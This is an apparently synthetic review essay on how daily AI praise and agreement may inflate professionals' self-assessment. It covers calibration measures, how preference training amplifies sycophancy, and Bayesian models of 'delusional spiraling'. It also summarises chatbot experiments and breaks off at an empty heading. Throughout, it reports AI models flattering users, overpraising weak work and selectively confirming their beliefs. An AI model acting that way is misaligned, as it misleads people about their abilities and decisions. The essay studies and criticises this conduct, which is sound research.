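# Effects of sustained AI affirmation on how professionals judge their own ability and work

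## What self-assessment and AI affirmation are, and how each is measured

Psychologists have long studied how well people judge their own performance. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often agree with users and praise their writing. When professionals consult an assistant every working day, this agreement and praise might change how good they think they are, and the change might grow with time.

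A lawyer might paste a draft into an AI assistant each morning, ask for feedback, revise with its help and file the result. If most replies begin by calling the draft strong, after a year she may believe that the briefs she files are good, that she could write equally good ones alone, and that most of what is good in them is hers. Any of these beliefs could be wrong while the others are right, so each needs its own check. The first concerns her assisted performance, the quality or speed of the work she does with AI, which graders can score without knowing who wrote it. The second concerns her unaided ability, and the only real check is to have her write a brief without the assistant. The third concerns her share of the work and is the hardest to check. Chat logs show who typed which words, but one sentence from her may have settled the whole line of argument, which a word count would not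 show. Psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, is separate from all three beliefs, since she can feel that a brief is hers while knowing that the assistant drafted half of it.

Koch (2026) points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that before AI, a novice's essay read like a novice's essay, so writers could learn something about their own competence from their work. With AI, the essay can look expert even though part of the competence behind it is the system's. People may then judge themselves by the output, and they can overrate the output too, as Fernandes and colleagues found when people solved law-school admission problems with AI.

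### Ways of being wrong about oneself

*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, separates several errors that are all called "overconfidence". Overestimation is believing that one performed better than one did. Researchers measure it by subtracting the real score from the guessed one. If a lawyer thinks nine of her ten citations are accurate and seven are, she overestimates by two. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher than one does. Researchers can measure it directly by comparing a person's guessed rank with the true one. When the true ranks are unknown, they usually rely on the "better than average" effect. If 80% of a firm's lawyers place themselves in the top half, at least 30% of the firm's lawyers are wrong, but researchers can't tell from this figure which ones.

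Overprecision is being more certain that a belief is right than the evidence allows. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure, such as the damages a court will award, and then counting how often it does. These ranges can contain the true figure as little as half the time, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

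Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their scores yet believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. An AI assistant that makes drafting easier could therefore reduce overestimation and increase overplacement even if it never flatters the user, so a study that measures only one of them may give a misleading picture of "overconfidence".

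Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a given kind of task, so it concerns future performance. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate, on a numbered scale, how sure they are that they could do each of several named tasks, such as drafting a motion in a day. A high rating can be called overconfident only after it is compared with actual performance. The wording also needs care, because people rating "I can draft a motion in a day" may be assuming they would have the AI assistant's help. A global self-estimate is broader than self-efficacy. It is a person's overall view of how good they are at something, built up from many single judgments.

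### Calibration and sensitivity: a worked example

Metacognition is the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking, knowledge and performance. To measure it closely, researchers have people make many judgments for which the right answers are known, and rate their confidence in each. From these data, researchers can calculate calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a well-calibrated lawyer is right on about 70% of the judgments to which she gives 70% confidence. They can also calculate metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

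Suppose her confidence averages 80% and 60% of her judgments are right. She is overconfident by 20 points. Suppose also that her confidence averages 85 on the right answers and 72.5 on the wrong ones (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 72.5 = 80). The difference of 12.5 points is a simple measure of sensitivity. Now the assistant's praise adds 10 points to every rating:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Sensitivity (right minus wrong) |
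|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before praise | 85 | 72.5 | 80 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Praise adds 10 to every rating | 95 | 82.5 | 90 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Praise adds 12.5 to wrong answers only | 85 | 85 | 85 | 25 | 0 |

In the second row, her overconfidence has risen to 30 points and her sensitivity is unchanged. (This calculation assumes that no rating started above 90, since confidence is capped at 100.) She still has a useful sense of which judgments are shaky and could check those first. The last row is arguably worse for her clients, even though her overconfidence is lower, because praise given only for her mistakes leaves her unable to tell them from her successes.

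Subtracting accuracy from average confidence is a crude test of calibration, because errors can cancel. A lawyer who is overconfident by 20 points about contracts and underconfident by 20 points about torts may score zero. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a finer score, which groups the judgments by stated confidence. For each group, it squares the gap between the confidence f and the share correct c, then averages over all N judgments: C = (1/N) Σ n(f − c)², where n is the number of judgments in the group. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

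Sensitivity also has several measures. A common one is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is the chance that a person rates their confidence higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, and adding 10 points to every rating does not change it.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on existing human data. The simple difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers was the most stable from one day to the next, but its reliability was only 0.53 with 100 judgments and 0.75 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 50 judgments, scores from odd and even trials agreed poorly for most measures. The difference also grew a lot when the task got easier, and somewhat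 when average confidence rose, so the clean separation in the table is an idealisation. Dividing sensitivity by the level a person's task performance predicts removes most of the dependence on difficulty, but those ratios were much less stable between days. These limits are a problem for research on AI because assistance changes how hard the task is, and a lawyer in an ordinary office is unlikely to rate hundreds of judgments with known answers.

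Many studies ask for a single rating, such as "how good are you at this, from 1 to 10?" Fleming and Lau explain that a gap between this rating and a test score may come from a general habit of rating oneself highly or from failing to notice one's own errors, and researchers cannot tell which from a single rating.

### The forms that affirmation takes

Affirmation here means agreement, validation or praise that an AI system gives a user about their views, actions, work or abilities, whether warranted or not. Sycophancy is affirmation that the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant. If a lawyer's brief is excellent, a reply that calls it excellent is affirmation but not sycophancy.

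An assistant can agree with a lawyer's claims (the limitation period has expired), endorse her actions (she was right to refuse the settlement), praise her work (the brief is persuasive) or praise her as a person (she has a gift for argument). A reply can do one of these without the others, such as calling her brilliant while rejecting her legal point. They probably also relate to different self-judgments. If the assistant wrote half the brief, its praise for the brief applies to her assisted performance, but she may take it as a judgment of her unaided ability.

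Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Forty-four papers cover explicit agreement with a user's factual errors, and 12 cover explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Only one covers the implicit counterpart to praise, in which a model lowers its standards or defers to the user's supposed competence without saying anything flattering. This form may matter as much as praise to a professional who wants criticism of a draft. The 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed were unsure whether it counts as sycophancy, rating it 0.21 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.74 for unwarranted praise.

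Two tests of "sycophancy" can therefore give the same model opposite rankings. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures social validation and framing, ranked Gemini the least. Some newer work scores the components separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* uses separate nine-point ratings for agreement and flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* provides a rating scale for conversations with no right answer. Its validation studies found that people associate the excitement facet with good qualities in an assistant, but not the obsequiousness facet.

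Experiments on AI affirmation need a neutral comparison. If people are more confident after using an affirming chatbot than after using a critical one, the praise may have raised their confidence or the criticism may have lowered it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* addresses this by comparing an actively affirming assistant with a neutral one, and two of its studies also include a challenging assistant.

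### Why models affirm

Cheng's research found that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, and Cheng (2025) warns that affirmation can create "an illusory sense of credentialing independent of merit". The usual explanation for the higher rate is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer those that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score such replies higher.

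Training can also magnify sycophancy, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply gets one point more reward than every correcting reply, training at β = 1 raises the agreement rate to 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. At β = 2 the rate is about 76%. If correcting replies get the higher reward instead, training reduces sycophancy.

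Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a user's error. The models scored the agreeing replies higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Nobody has tested this, but a professional who gives a thumbs-up to feedback on their own draft is in that position.

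The preference data seem to favor agreement less than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets and measured how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference occurred where agreement was appropriate, for example when users made valid claims about their own actions and work. There were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point margin on invalid moral claims in one dataset, but the data showed no general preference for flattery. A modest preference for agreement is still compatible with the amplification result, and a model rewarded for confirming good work may learn to give confirmation more generally.

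Some sycophancy begins before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages. Every base model, before any preference training, shifted towards a claim that the user put in the question. Dropping a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of experts named preference learning as the primary cause of sycophancy. They are probably right about models giving way to objections, but less clearly right about other forms of sycophancy.

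Companies that build products on these models can add their own affirmation. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied a commercial tutoring platform that gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to "consistently use positive, motivating language". Model developers sometimes reduce affirmation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the update was sycophantic.

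### Scoring excessive praise

Most of this research is about AI agreeing with users. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the praise a professional regularly hears from AI. It sets out to score praise against what the user has earned. For example, a five-year-old has earned some praise for solving 5 + 5, but a mathematics professor hasn't.

In their method, an AI annotator goes through a reply sentence by sentence, marks any praise of the person, the process or the outcome, and rates the intensity of each instance from 0 to 1. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise. Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution minus the quality expected from that user, and it rises along an S-shaped curve with an upper limit. The sycophancy score is observed praise minus warranted praise, with a floor of zero, so a reply that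 praises too little does not count as sycophantic. The researchers calculate this score separately for the person, the process and the outcome, then combine the three using weights fitted to their own judgments of 1,000 replies.

The study used 13,200 test cases with invented users, from children to professors, on school mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and judging vague statements that sound profound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 12.0% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of chemistry replies but 41.9% of moral-reasoning replies, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. Praise was mostly proportionate on subjects with an answer key, but much professional work, such as briefs, strategy memos and designs, has none.

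Most of the excess was praise of the work, often for insight or nuance that was not there. One reply described the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality." Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen, and from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4. The two GPT-5.4 figures average about 11%, which does not match the paper's overall figure of 15.1% for that model, although the other three models' figures are consistent with their overall rates.

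The most telling result for self-assessment is that GPT-5.4's praise rose far less than the praise its users had earned. Between the least and the most deserving tenth of cases, earned praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12 on the study's scale, while the praise users received rose from 0.43 to 1.87. Such replies give a lawyer only weak evidence of which of her drafts are good, even if no single compliment is outrageous.

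The scores are more trustworthy if other people would set the threshold in the same place. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed moderately with the researchers (a kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The score still tracked the teachers' judgments better than a general-purpose AI judge did. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that no value-free threshold exists. They also used simulated users and short conversations, and did not measure how praise affects people's opinions of themselves.

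### Three meanings of "cumulative"

People who worry about daily praise often call its effects cumulative, a word that can mean at least three things. Suppose researchers randomly assign lawyers to use either an affirming assistant or a neutral one, and regularly compare both groups' self-ratings with their unaided work.

Persistence means that the effect outlasts the exposure. The data would show a gap in overconfidence between the groups that remains after both have stopped using the assistant. The length of the break matters, because a gap that remains after ten minutes does not show that the effect lasts three months. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed the confidence that an AI expressed and stayed raised after the AI was removed. That effect persisted, but it came from the AI's expressed confidence rather than from praise.

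Accumulation means that the effect grows with the number of exposures. The gap might be 3 points after ten affirming replies, 6 after fifty and 9 after two hundred. A gap that jumps to 5 points on the first day and stays there for a year has persisted without accumulating. Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns with one before-and-after comparison, so they need repeated measurements or groups that receive different amounts of affirmation. An effect can also accumulate without persisting much, for example by growing over an afternoon's session and vanishing overnight.

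An effect is self-reinforcing when it brings about more of its own cause. The lawyer thinks better of her drafts, so she seeks out more praise or argues with the AI until it softens its criticism, and the extra affirmation raises her opinion again. Self-reinforcement can look just like accumulation on a graph of confidence alone, so researchers must also record how much affirmation each person receives. If the effect is self-reinforcing, a rise in self-rating should predict more affirmation later, after controlling for the quality of the drafts, and confidence should grow more slowly if experimenters hold the amount of affirmation fixed.

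Some evidence already supports parts of such a loop on the AI's side. Asking "What do you think?" draws more excessive praise. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations. Memory may also increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. But their profiles were synthetic and fixed in advance, so the experiment could not show whether a user's growing confidence would change the profile and lead to more agreement.

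## Models of how repeated affirmation could change a self-estimate

Daily affirmation can have a cumulative effect only if single replies change a person's overall view of their ability. Psychologists have studied how people form this view, mostly with short games in which they judge dots on a screen. Other researchers have built mathematical models of people talking to agreeable chatbots. This work shows what would make the effect level off or keep growing, but it cannot establish how a lawyer responds to a year of praise.

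### From single moments of confidence to a global self-estimate

Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, ran three online experiments with 29, 29 and 46 people. On each trial, people saw two boxes of dots and picked the one with more. Each short block mixed two versions of this task. Each version was either easy or hard, and either showed people whether each choice was right or gave no feedback. At the end of the block, people chose the version they thought they had done better on, and in the first experiment they also rated their ability at each. Their score on the chosen version set a cash bonus, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

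In the first experiment, people got 85% of easy trials and 67% of hard ones right, with or without feedback. But feedback strongly affected how well they thought they had done. When a block paired a hard version that gave feedback with an easy version that did not, people chose the hard one more often, by 28 percentage points, although they had done worse on it. They also rated their ability lower without feedback, so reluctance to bet on an unknown score probably doesn't fully explain their choices. Rouault and colleagues call this underestimation, meaning that people judged themselves lower than they did with feedback, not necessarily lower than their true score.

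Without feedback, people seem to rely on how sure they felt at each choice. In the third experiment, they rated their confidence after every choice that got no feedback. At the end, they usually picked the version with the higher average confidence, and their accuracy and speed did not help predict this pick any further. In the second experiment, longer blocks helped people tell the easy version from the hard one when both gave feedback, but not when neither did.

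A lawyer who rarely hears anything about her drafts may therefore begin by underestimating herself, and some affirmation could bring her self-estimate closer to the truth. This is a guess, because it extends results from dot games that lasted minutes to a career that lasts decades. In the experiments in *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*, people were more overconfident about single judgments than about their performance over a whole series, so a global self-estimate is not a plain average of confidence in single judgments. Praise that adds 10 points to the lawyer's confidence in each paragraph might add less than 10 to her view of herself as a writer.

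Feedback can distort a global self-estimate even when it is all true. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) had 230 people, and then another 278, play perception and memory games. An "auditor" occasionally checked an answer and truthfully reported whether it was right. In some blocks the auditor appeared mostly after right answers, and in others mostly after wrong ones. People rated their overall performance much higher in the blocks with mostly positive feedback (a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations), although their accuracy was the same. Katyal and colleagues compare the two kinds of block to encouraging and stern supervisors. An assistant that comments only on the good parts of a brief would resemble the encouraging supervisor, though none of its praise would count as sycophancy. The large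 difference is between mostly positive and mostly negative feedback, so it does not show how much positive feedback raises confidence above a neutral level. The carry-over into later blocks without feedback was small and mostly early.

The effect of invented praise can last somewhat longer. In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* (Van Marcke, 2024), 48 students trained on three visual games and saw five feedback screens for each, comparing them with earlier players. The scores were made up, and were mostly good for one game, average for another and mostly bad for the third. The students then made 216 choices per game without feedback. Their confidence averaged 4.79 out of 6 after good scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after bad ones, with no difference in accuracy. The difference in confidence between the games with good and average scores shrank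 from 0.19 in the first third of these choices to 0.11 in the last, so the effect faded slowly but lasted for the rest of the session.

One reason that it lasts may be that global and local confidence sustain each other. Van Marcke, Braem and Desender (2025), in *Bidirectional Interactions between Local and Global Confidence Explain the Pervasive Effect of Confidence Biases*, told 40 people that they were among the best players at one game and among the worst at another. Afterwards, with no more feedback, people rated their confidence in each choice and, every ten trials, their overall ability. Their last ten confidence ratings predicted the overall rating, with recent ones counting most, and a high overall rating predicted more confidence in the choices that followed. Van Marcke and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a running average:

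new global confidence = (1 − θ) × old global confidence + θ × latest local confidence

Here θ is the weight of the latest moment. In their model, high global confidence also reduces the evidence a person needs to feel sure, which keeps local confidence high. This loop can maintain a bias after the praise has ended, but the experiment does not show that it makes the bias grow. *The future of metacognition research* suggests that stable self-beliefs may form when people pool such moments over longer and longer periods, but says that there is still no precise model of how the levels connect.

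### A simple learning rule

A running average can also illustrate what a year of AI feedback might do. The following rule uses invented parameters, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose a lawyer rates her ability from 0 to 100, and let e be the number of points by which she overrates herself. The assistant's feedback overstates her ability by b points, plus k points for every point of e. If k is above zero, the effect is self-reinforcing. A share w of her feedback comes from real outcomes, which on average show her true ability. The average error in all her feedback is then (1 − w)(b + ke). With each piece of feedback, she moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

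new e = e + a[(1 − w)(b + ke) − e]

She stops moving when the part in square brackets is zero. Solving for e gives the resting point:

e* = (1 − w)b / (1 − (1 − w)k)

With b = 10 and a = 0.1, a lawyer who starts with an accurate self-estimate would end up as follows:

| k (extra inflation per point of e) | w (share from real outcomes) | Resting point e* | Pieces of feedback to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
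| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90 | 69 |
| 1 | 0 | none, e keeps growing | – |

Under constant flattery, a lawyer's self-estimate levels off. Once she overrates herself by 10 points, a reply that overstates her ability by 10 points agrees with what she already thinks. If flattery also increases by k points for each point she overrates herself, k = 0.5 doubles the error at which she settles, but her self-estimate still levels off. It grows without limit only if (1 − w)k is at least 1, where w is the weight of real outcomes in her feedback. Even with no real outcomes, each point of overestimation would have to add at least a full point of flattery. A small share of real outcomes may not help much if k is high, however, because her error could still reach 90 points on a 100-point scale before levelling off.

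Nobody has measured k, the extra inflation that follows from a point of overconfidence. The earlier findings on user pushback and stored profiles suggest that k is above zero, but they don't show how large it is.

The speed of learning also affects how long a study needs to run. If a is 0.01 instead of 0.1, getting halfway takes about 69 pieces of feedback at k = 0 and 138 at k = 0.5 (with w = 0). At ten affirming replies per working day, that is roughly seven or fourteen working days. A three-week trial, like one already run on affirming chatbots, could therefore end while the effect was still rising.

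The rule probably mispredicts what happens when praise stops. Under the rule, e falls only when real outcomes arrive, but the confidence of Van Marcke's students drifted back slightly without any feedback.

### A rational user who grows certain

The lawyer averages her feedback under this rule. If she instead treats each reply as new evidence for a claim, she can become more and more certain of it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could happen to someone who perfectly follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

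In one model, a user has seen some initial data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h|d₀). She picks a hypothesis h* according to these probabilities, tells the chatbot what it is, and receives an example. An impartial chatbot would draw its examples from the world, and after enough of them she would settle on the truth, provided it was among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d|h*), the distribution of data if h* were true. She doesn't know this and updates as if the examples came from the world.

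Suppose a chatbot user considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. A certain kind of example turns up 60% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. If she names A, the chatbot gives her that kind of example 60% of the time, and her belief in A rises on average from 50% to 52% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). If she names B, her belief in A falls on average to 48%. Users are equally likely to name either, so the average belief in A across many users stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, for any number of hypotheses, the expected value of p(h|d₀, d₁), her belief after the new example d₁, equals p(h|d₀), her belief before it.

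Each user, though, keeps seeing more examples. After several hundred, nearly all users are sure of whichever answer they named, A or B. If A is true, half of them are certain and wrong. This requires only that they mistake the chatbot's examples for a fair sample, and it can happen without vanity or wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone began with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five chatbots, four of which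 appear here:

| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | To fit the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet became slightly more confident. Confidence rose by similar amounts with the default and confirming chatbots, which suggests that an ordinary assistant may favor confirming examples without being instructed to.

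The other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be chance (p = 0.143), and the difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Most of the 62-point gap in confidence between the default and random conditions arose because random sequences made people doubt their answers, which was justified since most were wrong. The default chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points. Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

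The fifth chatbot is the most relevant to praise. It was told to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That is no worse than the default chatbot's 5.9%, so the choice of examples probably did more harm than the praise. The experiment also measured people's confidence in a guess about numbers rather than in themselves, and took the median person 5.4 minutes. It supports the model's mechanism but shows little about whether self-estimates keep rising over months.

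### Delusional spiraling

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use his case to introduce "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. They ask whether this could happen to an ideal reasoner.

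Their simulated user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of something, she says it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of data, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, giving whichever claim most supports her stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one piece of data at random.
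4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each supporting reply multiplies the odds the user assigns to her opinion by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more replies on one side than the other to be 99% sure (1.5¹² is about 130). A slight lean toward the false view makes her voice it more often, which draws more support for it and strengthens the lean.

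Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π) and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost no users did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. Fewer users became that sure with a chatbot that made random false claims, so agreement did harm beyond that of the falsehoods.

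Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true data could still mislead users by choosing which data to mention. When users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated π themselves, far fewer spiraled, but the rate stayed above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 upwards, because constant agreement is easy to notice and discount. A chatbot limited to true data misled these informed users more than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect statistically.

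By analogy, an assistant that praises every draft equally may do less harm to a sceptical lawyer than one whose praise depends partly on the draft's quality. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for an estimate that π, the rate at which a model picks evidence to please the user, is 50–70% in leading models. But SycEval measures how often models give way to rebuttals, which is a different behaviour.

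The beliefs in this simulation can approach complete certainty, whereas the error in the learning rule levels off under constant flattery. This is partly because "my legal argument is right" is a yes-or-no claim, while a person's ability is a matter of degree. Suppose each reply overstates a lawyer's ability by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and she sensibly averages the replies. Her estimate will typically be 10 points too high. After 4 replies, her 90% range extends about 12 points either side of her estimate, so it usually still includes her true ability. After 25 replies, it extends about 5 points either side and usually excludes her true ability. After 225, it extends less than 2. Her overestimation stays at 10 points while her overprecision keeps growing, so a study that recorded her self-rating as a single number, without a range, would find no accumulation.

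A self-reinforcing belief can stop short of certainty. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models conviction as a quantity that tends to return to the user's baseline while the chatbot's feedback pushes it away. The strength of that feedback, a (not the a in the learning rule), is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. If either is zero, there is no loop. For a user with no initial lean, the belief locks in only when a exceeds 2r, where r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views unaided. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and at a = 2 the modeled user ends up about 90% sure of one view or the other. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit these numbers to real people, so the model establishes that a threshold is possible but does not establish its value for them.

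### Which assumptions fail for professionals

The simulated users in both Bayesian models learn about the world only through the chatbot. Professionals also learn from clients, tests and deadlines. For example, a judge may reject an argument, a building inspector may find a fault, or a project may take twice as long as planned. In the learning rule, these outcomes raise w. Ghosh and colleagues likewise find that strong enough genuine evidence can reverse a belief that has locked in.

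Outcomes do more to correct a mistaken self-estimate when they are clearer evidence of ability. Suppose a lawyer wrongly believes that her aggressive style persuades judges, and says so every time she consults an assistant that always agrees. If each reply carries as much weight as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a court result that points the right way 60% of the time offsets, on average, only a fifth of one reply's effect. A result that points the right way 90% of the time offsets the effect of about four replies. Case outcomes depend heavily on the facts, the judge and the other side, so many are probably nearer to 60% than to 90%. They also arrive months after the assistant's praise, which takes seconds.

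People do not always give honest outside feedback either. Chandra and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to "yes-men", subordinates who constantly agree with a superior. Research on the flattery of chief executives examines a similar problem. If a senior partner's associates admire everything she writes, they may add to the AI's affirmation instead of correcting it.

Some assumptions make the models too pessimistic about professionals. The simulated user states her opinion in every round, whereas few lawyers tell an assistant how talented they think they are. A lawyer's self-estimate might still show in the conversation, for example in how she reacts to criticism, but k would probably be smaller for beliefs about ability than for legal opinions. Many professionals also know that assistants flatter, and may discount routine praise almost entirely.

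The assumption that real outcomes correct self-estimates may be too optimistic. When a lawyer wins with a brief she wrote with AI, the result is evidence of her assisted performance. If she takes it as evidence of her unaided ability, it inflates her self-estimate. Suppose the assistant improves her work by 15 points and she credits all of it to herself. Real outcomes then pull e towards 15 instead of zero, and the resting point becomes ((1 − w)b + 15w) / (1 − (1 − w)k). With b = 10, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, it rises from 6.7 to 16.7. More such outcomes would not correct her estimate of what she can do alone.

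## Single-session experiments on affirming chatbots

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that were either more or less affirming, then measured their opinions, choices or self-ratings soon afterwards. Some found that affirmation made people surer of themselves. Others found that an ordinary, fairly agreeable chatbot moved people away from their first thoughts, or that people became more confident regardless of how much the chatbot affirmed them.

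### Political opinions and "better than average" ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a brief conversation with a chatbot running GPT-4o. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four versions of the chatbot: one instructed to validate the person's view, one instructed to question it, one with no special instructions, and a control that talked about owning cats and dogs.

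*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot instructed to affirm users raised their certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their views slightly more extreme, by about 2.7 points. A disagreeable chatbot made views about 2.3 points less extreme. A chatbot without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

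The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, with 1,183 people, some affirming chatbots gave facts that supported the person's view, while others validated it without giving any facts. The researchers split the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. People ended up with more extreme views after affirmation than after disagreement only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove certainty and extremity, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

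This result makes sense for political opinions. A fact about gun deaths is evidence about gun control, and a person who hears only the facts on her side cannot see what the chatbot left out. Praise such as "That's a thoughtful position" is pleasant to hear but gives her no new reason to hold the position. But the result may not apply to judgments of one's own work. If a lawyer asks whether her brief is persuasive, "it's very persuasive" answers her question, so praise alone could change her opinion of the brief.

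Rathje and colleagues also found that affirming chatbots inflated people's ratings of themselves as "better than average" on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is a measure of overplacement. Since the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and a short chat about politics doesn't make anyone more intelligent, the effect must come from how people saw themselves rather than from their real standing. Some people may have underrated themselves before, so not everyone necessarily became less accurate. The chatbots affirmed political views rather than intelligence, so agreement on one subject seems to have improved people's opinion of themselves more generally. The effect might also be a good mood that wears off by the next day.

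### Personal conflicts

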